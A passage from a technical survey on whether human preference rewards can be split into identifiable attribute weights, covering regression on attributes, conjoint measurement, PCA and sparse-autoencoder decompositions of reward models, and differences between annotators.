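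Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show why a poorly measured direction matters for training. They assume a reward that is linear in known features, and their main guarantee limits the error less tightly in directions where the observed differences vary less. This is enough for predicting choices on similar pairs but not for picking the response with the highest estimated reward, since that response may lie in a direction where the comparisons provide little information. For any number of comparisons, they can construct a case where the expected loss from picking this way is at least 0.1. In the medical example, if chance errors gave fluency too much weight and competence too little, training would favour fluent answers by writers who don't know the field, a kind of answer that was rare in the data.

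As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data represent poorly. With sufficient coverage, the loss then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. Pessimism protects the language model from acting on badly estimated weights but does not improve the estimates.

Overlapping attributes are common in practice. For summaries of radiology reports, Shen and colleagues use 29 automatic measures, including four versions of one word-overlap score and three of another. They fix the sum of the weights, which leaves 28 independent directions in which the weights can vary, and ten comparisons can inform at most ten of these. In simulations where the choices followed their model and prior, nominal 90% intervals for the weights still contained the true value about 89% of the time with ten comparisons. The intervals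 are for weights divided by a noise parameter, so they combine how much the user cares about each measure with how consistently the user chooses. A developer can therefore report the remaining uncertainty accurately, at least when the model and prior are correct.

Steadier weight estimates do not necessarily give better models. In all three of Shen and colleagues' tasks, their estimates varied less between samples of up to 100 comparisons than maximum-likelihood estimates did. Yet language models simulating users often preferred the outputs of models merged with the maximum-likelihood weights. Many sets of weights may produce similar outputs, so successful personalisation is weak evidence that the weights are right.

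### What it takes to read a weight as an effect

Developers usually want a weight to do more than summarize past choices. "One point of fluency adds 1 to the reward" sounds like a prediction about what would happen if someone made an answer more fluent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give four assumptions under which a reward model can predict which response annotators would choose if shown a given prompt and pair of responses.

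Consistency means that the recorded label is the choice the annotator would make if assigned that pair. It would fail if, for example, her choice also depended on which pairs her colleagues received. Unconfoundedness means that nothing affects both which pairs annotators see and how they choose. Assigning pairs at random would ensure this. The condition may fail when people write their own prompts, for example if medical experts both ask about niche topics and like jargon.

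Because no dataset could contain every possible text, the other two assumptions concern attributes. Latent sufficiency requires the attributes to capture everything in the texts that affects the choice. Latent positivity requires every combination of attribute values to have a nonzero probability of occurring in the data. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that professional questions tend to get formal answers, so informal answers to them are rare. They add that such gaps are likely to be larger when people who judge by different objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, also write different prompts.

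These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and a linear reward can be recovered under a much weaker condition than latent positivity. Three attributes scored from 0 to 4 have 125 possible combinations. If the reward could be any function of the three scores, a developer would have to determine 124 separate reward differences. A linear reward has only three weights, so three suitable pairs are enough, even if most of the 125 combinations never occur. A reward that is still a sum but gives each step on a scale its own value falls in between, with four unknowns per attribute, or 12 in total.

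The linear model needs less data only because it assumes that each component has the same weight for every kind of question. Suppose the data contain no pair of answers to a professional question that differ in formality. The model can still learn the weight of formality from casual questions and apply it to professional ones. If professionals care more about formality, the prediction will be wrong, and nobody could detect the error from the existing data.

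Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. If the reward in the medical example also includes ½ × faithfulness × fluency, good prose is worth more in an accurate answer. Response A (3, 1, 2) then has a reward of 10.5 and response B (2, 3, 1) has 11, so 38% of annotators choose A. Responses (4, 0, 2) and (3, 2, 1) have the same attribute difference, (1, −2, 1), but their rewards are 10 and 12, so only 12% choose the first. With interactions, the attribute difference no longer determines the choice probability, and fluency no longer has a single weight.

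A developer can include products of attributes as extra columns in the regression. The spanning condition then applies to the longer list, so the products must vary separately from the attributes. With all pairwise products included, three attributes require six weights and ten attributes require 55. The extra columns also tend to be correlated with the original ones, which increases the variance of the estimated weights.

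### The UltraFeedback experiment

In the experiment described earlier, with a reward made up of truthfulness and instruction-following, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection with scores for several attributes. The labels had no noise, so the response with the higher total always won. They selected training pairs so that the differences in the two scores had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, then tested the models on new pairs of the same kind and on pairs with a correlation of −0.8.

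On new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation in training to 67.6% at a correlation of 0.9. On the pairs with negative correlation, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, would therefore have shown only a small part of this larger drop.

Even at a correlation of 0.9, some pairs differ mostly in truthfulness and others mostly in instruction-following, so the design meets the spanning condition. This is consistent with Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's description of the failure as statistical.

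Variance inflation in the weights cannot be the whole explanation. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance grows by a factor of only about 1.6, and a regression on the actual scores with noise-free labels would recover the ratio of the weights almost exactly. The reward models had a harder task, because they had to learn from text what truthfulness and instruction-following look like. Even when the two attributes were uncorrelated in training, the models got about 3 in 10 familiar pairs wrong. When two attributes usually rise and fall together, a feature of the text that tracks both predicts the labels well, so training does little to make the model learn them separately.

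The test set may also be harder in itself. Its score differences have a correlation of −0.8, so they partly cancel in the total. If both have the same spread, the typical reward difference is about 28% smaller than with uncorrelated attributes. This could explain why even the model trained without correlation did worse on this test set. The same reasoning suggests that accuracy on familiar pairs should have risen with the training correlation, but it fell slightly, so the smaller reward differences are at most part of the explanation.

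### Whether the reward is a sum at all

All of these methods assume that the reward can be divided into one part for each attribute. Gérard Debreu (1960) and, independently, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964) developed the theory of conjoint measurement, which gives conditions under which such a division is possible. The theory starts from a ranking of combinations of attributes and does not assume that the attributes can be measured as quantities.

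One condition is independence, also called single cancellation, which requires that annotators who prefer more fluency at one level of faithfulness prefer it at every level. Clinicians might violate this if they prefer smooth prose in accurate answers but clumsy prose in wrong ones, because clumsiness makes errors easier to spot. No sum of separate components could then reproduce their ranking, whatever scale the developer used for each attribute.

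With two attributes, independence is not enough to guarantee an additive form, so the theory adds a condition called double cancellation. If each answer is written as (faithfulness, fluency), the condition requires annotators who prefer (3, 1) to (2, 2) and (2, 0) to (1, 1) to also prefer (3, 0) to (1, 2). In each of the first two comparisons, one point of faithfulness outweighs one point of fluency, so in a sum the two points of faithfulness must outweigh the two points of fluency. Rankings that meet both conditions, along with further technical conditions on how finely the attributes vary, have an additive form. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, note that the components are then unique up to positive affine transformations. All components must share one unit for the total to remain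 a sum, but each can have its own zero point. Comparisons can therefore support only claims about changes in a component, and the faithfulness component of 6 in response A depends on the convention that a faithfulness score of 0 contributes nothing.

Additivity is a stronger claim under the Bradley–Terry model than under noiseless choice, so whether an additive split exists can depend on what the developer assumes about noise. Suppose the value of an answer is faithfulness multiplied by fluency, with both scores positive. An annotator who always chooses the higher value behaves as if she were adding the logarithms of the two scores, which is an additive form. But suppose she chooses with Bradley–Terry noise and the product is her reward. Writing scores as (faithfulness, fluency), (3, 1) then beats (2, 1) with log-odds of 1, while (3, 3) beats (2, 3) with log-odds of 3. The effect of a point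 of faithfulness depends on fluency, so the reward is not a sum of separate terms for the two. Adding logarithms would give the right ranking but the wrong probabilities.

A developer can also test this directly by finding pairs that differ by the same step in faithfulness, with everything else equal within each pair, and checking whether the log-odds are the same when both answers are fluent as when both are clumsy. Ordinary data may have few such pairs.

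Even when the reward is a sum, equal increases in a component need not be worth the same. In an example from Auriau and colleagues, one car buyer values an increase in range from 100 to 200 kilometres at 2, while another, who drives shorter distances, values it at 10. Their model therefore gives each attribute a value function made of straight segments, each with its own slope. It learns the slopes from matching questions, such as what price would make a car with a range of 400 kilometres as attractive as one with a range of 200 kilometres that costs €30,000. A truthful answer gives an exact equation between the components, which is more information than a choice gives, but annotators would probably find it harder to adjust the fluency of a medical answer than the price of a car.

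A more serious problem is that the weights may change from one pair to another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats both the relevant attributes and their weights as dependent on the prompt and the two responses. If the weights could differ for every pair, each pair would add three unknowns but only one equation, so no amount of data would identify the weights without some restriction on how they change.

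Bower and Balzano restrict the change by assuming that people compare two items only on the attributes that stand out, and that the researcher knows the rule that selects those attributes. One such rule keeps only the attribute with the largest difference. Responses A and B differ most in fluency, so annotators who followed this rule would ignore A's advantages in faithfulness and competence, and 88% would choose B. The spanning condition still applies, but to the differences with the ignored attributes set to zero. If competence is never the attribute that differs most, its weight cannot be identified, even if it differs in every pair.

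Survey data that Bower and Balzano cite suggest that such effects are real. People judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. All chose district A over B, 67% chose B over C, but only 70% chose A over C. If the choices had depended on one fixed score for each district, A's lead over C should have been at least as large as its lead over B. Bower and Balzano suggest that one feature, how far a district's shape is from being convex, stands out when people compare A with B or C. B and C look similar in many respects, so people comparing those two have to consider all the features. But judging shapes on a map is very different from judging medical answers, and the example does not show how often annotators of text behave like this.

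Evidence about text is harder to interpret. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that adding all its features to a reward model improved performance much more than adding any one of them, and suggests that the features complement and interact with each other. But several useful features can also add up to a large improvement in a purely additive model. Establishing an interaction would require comparing a model that includes products of features with one that doesn't.

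### Missing attributes and inaccurate scores

Spanning guarantees that only one set of weights fits within the chosen model. The weights can still be wrong if the model leaves out an attribute that matters, which violates latent sufficiency. Suppose the developer scores faithfulness and fluency but not competence. If one extra point of fluency comes with an average of 0.8 extra points of competence when faithfulness is the same, the linear approximation gives an estimated fluency weight of about

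$$1 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$$

instead of 1. This is omitted-variable bias. More labels make the estimate of 1.8 more precise without moving it towards 1. A default towards tidy layout, in Xing's sense of a pull unrelated to reward, would have the same effect if tidy answers were usually also the fluent ones.

In a logistic regression, leaving out an attribute that affects preferences acts as extra noise and shrinks the estimated weights of the others, even if it is unrelated to them. Suppose the omitted competence difference is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the other differences are. A response with a one-point advantage in faithfulness then wins with log-odds of 3 half the time and 1 the other half. It wins 84% of the time on average, which implies a weight of 1.67 instead of 2. The fluency weight similarly appears to be 0.80 instead of 1. The ratio of the two weights stays close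 to 2, which is another reason to trust ratios more than sizes.

Measuring more attributes can capture preferences that a short list would miss. *Preference learning in shades of gray*, for example, detected slight preferences for longer and more positively worded responses, which a list limited to faithfulness, fluency and competence would not include. But each new attribute that overlaps with the existing ones increases the variance of their weights. Removing an overlapping attribute reduces the variance, but the weights of the remaining attributes then absorb its effect. With limited data, a developer has to accept some extra variance or some misattributed effects.

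Errors in the scores cause a further bias. If faithfulness scores contain random errors, the regression underestimates the weight of faithfulness and attributes part of its effect to any attribute correlated with it. For example, suppose the true weights are 2 for faithfulness and 1 for fluency, and the true differences in the two attributes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. If fluency scores are exact but the errors in the faithfulness differences have as much variance as the true differences, the linear approximation gives weights of about 0.86 for faithfulness and 1.57 for fluency. Fluency then wrongly appears more important than faithfulness, even with unlimited data.

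This pattern is plausible in medicine, because checking an answer against a guideline is harder than judging its prose. Random scoring errors would then make clinicians appear to value style more than they do. Systematic errors, such as raters giving fluent answers higher marks for faithfulness, would distort the weights differently.

Score differences are also noisier than the scores themselves. Suppose 80% of the variance in faithfulness scores reflects real faithfulness and 20% is random error. If the true faithfulness of two answers to the same question has a correlation of 0.5, only 67% of the variance in their score difference is real, because subtraction removes what the answers share but combines their errors. A published reliability figure for individual scores will therefore be higher than the reliability of the differences used in the regression. A developer could estimate the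 error and correct for it by collecting repeated ratings of the same answers.

### A regression on reward-model scores

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied regression to a reward model instead of to annotators' choices. This is easier because the reward model gives a number for every response, so a developer doesn't have to infer reward differences from noisy choices. The developer can also use it to score any text, including combinations of attributes that annotators never compared.

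Revel and colleagues used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The language model GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text as having or lacking each of 19 features. Two features, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets of training. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones a reward model might learn by accident. The researchers regressed the reward scores on the features, with a separate constant for each pair to remove the effect of the prompt. They call each feature's coefficient its feature imprint. It estimates how much higher the score is for a text that has the feature than for one that lacks it, with the other listed features held constant.

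They compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one before and one after training on this dataset. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A change of units is unlikely to explain either shift, because the two models' scores spanned similar ranges (about 14 and 15 points), and rescaling could not reverse the sign for harmlessness. The result suggests that preference training moved the score towards harmlessness, an intended attribute, but left a considerable reward for eloquence.

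These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since both reward models have 435 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for the ones described earlier. The method still illustrates the problems above. Revel and colleagues followed common practice and removed any feature whose variance inflation factor exceeded 5. The factor is $1/(1 - R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the feature's variation that the other features predict, so the cut-off removes features that are more than 80% predictable. With only two features, the cut-off corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. The rule keeps the remaining estimates from becoming too imprecise, but it attributes any effect of the removed features to those that remain.

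The labels were another weakness. Some changed when a different language model did the labelling. According to GPT-4 Turbo's labels, neither response was better on helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Yes-or-no labels may miss many smaller differences, such as one harmless answer being more careful than another.

The imprints also do not reveal the weights behind the human choices. In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the response that the annotator had rejected. Some of these disagreements may come from noise in the human labels, but others may reflect attributes that the annotators valued and the reward model did not learn. Regressing the human choices on the feature differences would estimate the annotators' weights more directly, but it would reintroduce choice noise, and the developer could use only the pairs that people had compared.

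## Recovering components that nobody has measured

The regressions above need a score for every attribute of every answer. Without those scores, a researcher has only the texts and the annotators' choices.

### One total, endless sums

Choices determine at most the total reward $r$, up to a constant for each prompt, and a total does not determine its parts. Take any function $g$ of the prompt and response, such as the number of commas. Then

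$$r = g + (r - g)$$

splits the reward into two components that add up exactly. Someone who wants ten components can pick nine of them arbitrarily and let the tenth make up the remainder.

Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few attributes rules out most of these splits but still leaves infinitely many. In the earlier example, replacing faithfulness and fluency with their sum and difference gives the same reward, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 1.

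| | Faithfulness | Fluency | Sum | Difference | 2 × faithfulness + 1 × fluency | 1.5 × sum + 0.5 × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Response B | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 7 | 7 |

Competence adds 2 for A and 1 for B either way, so the totals are still 9 and 8.

The general proof is one line. Let $z$ be the list of attributes and $w$ the list of weights, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix, meaning a way of mixing the attributes that can be undone. Define mixed attributes $z' = Az$ and matching weights $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$. Then

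$$w' \cdot z' = w^\top A^{-1} A z = w \cdot z$$

Every response keeps its reward, so the choice probabilities don't change. This is the rotation ambiguity, except that $A$ can also stretch and skew the attributes. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about a reward model built from a few shared directions in a language model's internal summary of the text. They point out that a suitable mixture can give any of these directions any desired similarity to "fluency" without changing the model's predictions. They therefore report only quantities that mixing doesn't change, such as the direction of the total reward.

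One choice of $A$ makes the first new attribute equal to 2 × faithfulness + fluency + competence and gives the others a weight of zero. The annotators then appear to care only about overall quality. So if all annotators share one set of weights, we cannot tell from their labels that there is more than one component. (We can if their weights differ, as the next section explains.) Any further structure has to come from the texts or from an assumption.

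### Why independence is not enough

A natural assumption is that the attributes vary independently across answers, so that you cannot predict an answer's fluency from its faithfulness. Whether this assumption helps to recover the attributes depends on the shape of their distributions. If faithfulness and fluency are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, their sum and difference are also independent, so the texts cannot show which pair is the original. If each score is instead equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 4, the sum and difference are dependent. When the sum is 8, both scores must be 4 and the difference must be 0, but when the sum is 4, the difference could be anything from −4 to 4. A search for independent components would therefore reject the sum and difference.

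*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes the normal case as an old problem in factor analysis and the non-normal case as the basis of independent component analysis. That method recovers independent sources from observed mixtures when the mixing is linear. In text, linear mixing would mean that each number in the model's internal summary is a weighted sum of the attributes.

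If the mixing can be any smooth function, independence does very little to identify the components. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and their construction is simple enough to apply to the medical answers. It takes any two measurements, say average sentence length and one other, and replaces the second with its percentile among answers with the same sentence length. At every sentence length, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of sentence length, and the two quantities together contain all the information in the original pair. Sentence length therefore qualifies as an "independent component", and so would almost any other measurement. Non-normal distributions no longer help, because a nonlinear function can give a variable any distribution.

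Francesco Locatello and co-authors proved a similar result in 2019 for disentanglement, the attempt to train networks whose internal variables each follow one real factor. They showed that any set of independent factors has infinitely many alternatives that mix all the factors together but have exactly the same distribution. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated ones without labels.

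### Assumptions that single out one answer

Several stronger assumptions do restore uniqueness, and each makes a claim about preference data that could be false.

The oldest proof that components can be recovered assumes that the attributes are independent, non-normal and mixed linearly. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) credits it to Comon in 1994. Independence is doubtful here, since a writer who knows the field will probably also follow the guideline more closely. Using differences within pairs also weakens the non-normality that recovery depends on. If the two responses are independent draws, subtracting one from the other halves the excess kurtosis, a common measure of departure from a normal distribution.

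Sparsity means that most pairs differ in only a few attributes. If the differences in faithfulness were plotted against the differences in fluency, the points would then form a cross whose arms show the directions of the two attributes. The method would reject a description that used the sum and difference of these attributes, because a pair that differs only in fluency differs in both, which makes that description less sparse. But if faithfulness and competence nearly always change together, the sparsest description has one feature for both, and the method will merge two attributes that clinicians would want to keep separate.

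Data from several environments can also distinguish the true components from a mixture of them. Suppose faithfulness and fluency differences are uncorrelated everywhere. Both have variance 1 in answers written for hospitals, but in answers written for a patient forum, faithfulness has variance 4 and fluency has variance 1. The covariance between their sum and their difference is the faithfulness variance minus the fluency variance, which is 0 for the hospital answers and 3 for the forum answers. A researcher who requires uncorrelated components in both environments can therefore reject the mixture. This works only if the attributes themselves vary differently between environments. The factored reward model described earlier used environments that differ only in features irrelevant to the reward, which fits with its guarantee holding only up to an invertible transformation.

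An auxiliary variable is something observed about each answer, such as the medical specialty or which language model wrote it. The attributes must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must change with it in enough different ways. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* takes this approach. It calls the nonlinear problem "seriously unidentifiable" for independent samples with no temporal or similar structure, and preference pairs collected one by one are usually close to such samples. Datasets often record which model wrote each response, so that can serve as the variable, but the method's assumptions would fail if competence showed up differently in different models' writing.

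Even when one of these assumptions holds, the components can be recovered only in no particular order, with unknown sign and scale, and without names. They are also components of the texts, so annotators may ignore some of them, and finding out which ones matter still requires the regression from the previous section.

### Principal components of preference

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim to extract distinct aspects of preference from ordinary comparisons. Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, uses a frozen language model or reward model to turn each prompt and response into a list of a few thousand numbers. For each of about 550,000 pairs, they subtract the rejected response's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most,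 then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward, or head, that can score any response.

To adapt to a new user, the method measures how well each of the top 100 heads predicts a few of that user's choices, then averages the heads, giving more weight to the better predictors. Luo and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. The first covers five kinds of preference, including humour and scientific rigour, and the second, RewardBench, is a general test of reward models. Each adaptation used 5 labelled pairs on the first benchmark and 15 on RewardBench. As a control, they ran the same adaptation with heads pointing in random directions.

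| Base model and benchmark | One trained head, not adapted | Random heads (better of two kinds) | Principal-component heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, five preferences | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, five preferences | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The principal-component heads did best in every row. But on the five preferences with Gemma, random heads achieved nearly three quarters of the principal-component heads' improvement over the trained head. There is no reason to think a random direction is a component of anyone's preferences, so most of that improvement comes from having many directions and a few labels to choose among them.

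Luo and colleagues also tested heads individually. With Gemma, head 9 scored 96.4% on humour, compared with 69.0% for the trained head. Picking the best of 100 heads on the test data inflates this score, but not by enough to explain it, since the best of 100 heads guessing at random would typically reach about 64% on 80 pairs. Head 9 was also among the best for user-friendliness, and head 12 was the best for both storytelling and creativity. Because these heads are useful predictors of several attributes, they don't look like components of single attributes.

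A small calculation shows why. Suppose the lists of numbers contained only faithfulness and fluency, and the differences in each had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The covariance matrix and its principal axes are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\text{faithfulness} + \text{fluency}}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \frac{\text{faithfulness} - \text{fluency}}{\sqrt 2}$$

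with variances of 1.6 and 0.4 along the two axes. Neither attribute comes back. Any other positive correlation gives the same axes. With no correlation and equal variances, every pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well and the method has no basis for choosing. The answer also depends on units. If fluency differences had twice the standard deviation, the leading axis would be 0.33 × faithfulness + 0.94 × fluency. The method returns the attributes themselves only if they are uncorrelated and have different variances.

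The axes are normally unique, but only because principal component analysis requires them to be perpendicular and ordered by variance. Two teams with the same data would therefore report the same axes, but both would be wrong to call the first one fluency. Their agreement would come from applying the same rule, so it would not be evidence of what annotators based their preferences on.

The calculation barely uses the annotators' choices. The axes come from the average of $z z^\top$, where $z$ is now the chosen response's list minus the rejected one's. Swapping the two responses turns $z$ into $-z$ and leaves $z z^\top$ unchanged, so a researcher could compute the axes before anyone had labelled a pair. (If the program first subtracts the average difference, the labels affect the axes only through that average.) Preferences affect the result through the base model, if it is already a reward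 model, and through the few labels used for adaptation.

Luo and colleagues offer an argument, which they call approximate, linking the axes to preference learning. They assume that the differences between chosen and rejected responses average to zero, approximate the Bradley–Terry objective for small rewards, and obtain the equation for a principal axis with an unspecified constant $c$. But the constant is −¼, and with a negative constant the only solution is to set every weight to zero. That makes sense, because when the responses do not differ on average in any direction, no linear reward predicts the choices better than chance. The argument therefore does not justify the method, and only the method's results support it.

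### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders assume that each text involves only a few features, rather than that the axes are perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while reading, as a long list of features of which only a few are active. It is trained to rebuild the original activations from those few.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model called SARM around a sparse autoencoder. They first train the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it processes 50 million short passages of web text, using the activations at the end of each sentence. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the layer has activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this means 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at a time.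 They then discard the layers above, freeze the feature detector, and train the layers below together with one weight per feature on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is the sum of each active feature's strength multiplied by its weight, so SARM's score consists of components.

GPT-4o, a language model, described the features based on passages that activate them. A feature it associated with harmful advice has a negative weight, and one it associated with ethical considerations has a positive weight. The descriptions are loose. For example, one of the passages for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of the feature most strongly associated with safety by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere, so the feature can be used to control how safety is scored.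 Changing a weight can only affect texts in which its feature is active, so the result is informative because it shows that the feature was active mostly where it should be.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 when the feature detector started from random values, so the learned features help prediction. They may not match the annotators' criteria, however, because the autoencoder learned them from web text, not from preferences. Features may also divide an attribute differently than people do. *SparseRM* (2025), a related reward model, uses several features for truthfulness, and four of its ten most prominent features concern whether a statement is correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks".

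The search can also start from the comparisons themselves. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert both responses in a pair into text embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a description of that feature. A second model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues drop any feature whose description does not predict where it is active. They then use logistic regression to estimate each feature's effect on which response people prefer, holding the difference in length constant.

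Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. Jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit but lowered it in Anthropic's dataset.

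Movva and colleagues separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the choices cannot reveal a preference between the two. The spanning condition therefore also applies to attributes that nobody listed in advance, and how developers generate the responses affects which components anyone can find. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and its features mostly concern tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted for four answers reflecting diverse values, and its features mostly concern content.

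Some evidence connects these features to the annotators' reasons. Part of the Community Alignment dataset has written explanations of choices, which the method does not use. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is better evidence of recovery than predictive accuracy alone, though matching any one of four features is a lenient test and people's explanations may be wrong.

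A feature that predicts which response wins may not reflect the annotators' values. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability mostly seemed irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators were probably penalising irrelevance.

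For the medical answers, the most worrying gap would be faithfulness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Whether an answer agrees with a guideline depends on the guideline as well as the answer, and two answers that differ only in a dose may have almost identical embeddings. The list could therefore omit the attribute with the largest weight while including several versions of fluency and formatting.

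### Whether the same features come back

If sparsity singled out one set of features, retraining should find the same set. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how this depends on the amount of data. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from three language models and matched each autoencoder's features to those of a reference trained on 500 million. A strict match requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular ones) for both the direction that detects a feature and the direction that rebuilds it.

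With one common autoencoder design on a 2-billion-parameter model, only 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million. An older design did better, at 28% and 47%. The autoencoders still reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that individual features are reproducible. One middling match paired a feature for medical topics such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code.

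More data helped throughout, but even a very large sample may not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove that features will eventually agree, but they have to assume identifiability, meaning that every best solution contains the same features in some order. Earlier work that they summarise gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. The unstable features tended to fall within the same small subspaces each time, as would be expected if training could recover a subspace but not the particular axes within it (rotation ambiguity).

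These experiments used ordinary language models, so applying their results to SARM is an extrapolation. SARM's autoencoder appears to have learned from about 50 million activations, one per passage, which is similar in size to the largest reduced sample in these experiments. If its features are about as reproducible, a second training run might well not produce a close copy of the feature for ethical considerations. A developer who wants to treat that feature as a component of human preferences should at least retrain the autoencoder and look for it. Finding it again would be necessary but not sufficient, since principal axes are perfectly reproducible and can still mix two attributes.

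### Putting names to directions

A researcher who has recovered a direction must still interpret it. One method has a language model write pairs of answers that differ in a named quality, averages the difference in their embeddings, and checks whether the recovered direction points the same way. Eldagla and colleagues did this twice for six concepts, changing only the model that wrote the examples. Two estimates from the same model had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, but estimates from different models averaged 0.67. The similarity between models was 0.78 for fluency and −0.25 for repetition, which means the two "repetition" directions were somewhat opposed.

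The direction of the total reward was much steadier, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 between runs from ten random starts on the same data. Its similarity to the named concepts was only about 0.03 to 0.08, so the labels were less reliable than the direction they were supposed to explain. Five concepts relating to quality had an effective rank of 1.54, where 5 would mean five equally distinct directions and 1 would mean a single shared one. If a model represents "fluent" and "competent" in almost the same way, a researcher cannot determine which of them a direction stands for.

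### What an unidentified decomposition is good for

Supporters of these methods can correctly reply that prediction does not require the true components. The sum and difference of faithfulness and fluency carry the same information as the original pair, so anyone with labels for a new task can fit new weights to either pair and get the same rewards. The random heads in Luo and colleagues' experiment are good evidence of this. The choice of directions still affects how many labels are needed, since 5 labels cannot determine thousands of weights. With the same few labels, the principal-component heads did better than the random ones.

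Movva and colleagues found evidence that such features are useful in practice. On LMArena, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere. In Community Alignment, learning from 16 conversations how much weight each annotator gave to paragraphs over lists improved prediction by about 1.1%. In both cases the feature had to pick out the right examples, but it did not have to come from the only correct way of dividing up the reward.

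Editing a component by name is riskier, because no new labels are there to correct a wrong name. Suppose a hospital thinks its reward model overvalues polish, and it has mistaken the sum of faithfulness and fluency for fluency. It halves the weight on the sum, from 1.5 to 0.75. The new reward is

$$0.75 \times (\text{faithfulness} + \text{fluency}) + 0.5 \times (\text{faithfulness} - \text{fluency}) = 1.25 \times \text{faithfulness} + 0.25 \times \text{fluency}$$

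plus competence as before. Fluency now counts for a quarter of what it did, but the weight on faithfulness has also fallen, from 2 to 1.25. One point of competence used to make up for half a point of lost faithfulness, and now it makes up for 0.8. The hospital could find this out by collecting new comparisons between answers that differ in faithfulness, but the old choices and the predictions that fit them would give no sign of it.

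## What differences between annotators add

The annotators discussed so far have mostly shared one set of weights. Real annotators differ, and a pooled dataset hides those differences if it doesn't record who made each choice. When the data do record this, disagreement between annotators can reveal that the reward has more than one component, which one person's choices cannot.

### What an even split can hide

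When each annotator gives only one anonymous label, an even split between two answers can have different causes that the data can't distinguish. Suppose one medical answer is a point more faithful and a point less fluent than another, and annotators choose each half the time. They might all have weights of (1, 1, 1) for faithfulness, fluency and competence, so the two differences cancel and each annotator is equally likely to choose either answer. Half the annotators might instead have weights of (4, 0, 1) and choose the more faithful answer 98% of the time, while the other half have weights of (0, 4, 1) and choose it 2% of the time. Or all the annotators might consider the answers equally good but have no way to say so on the form.

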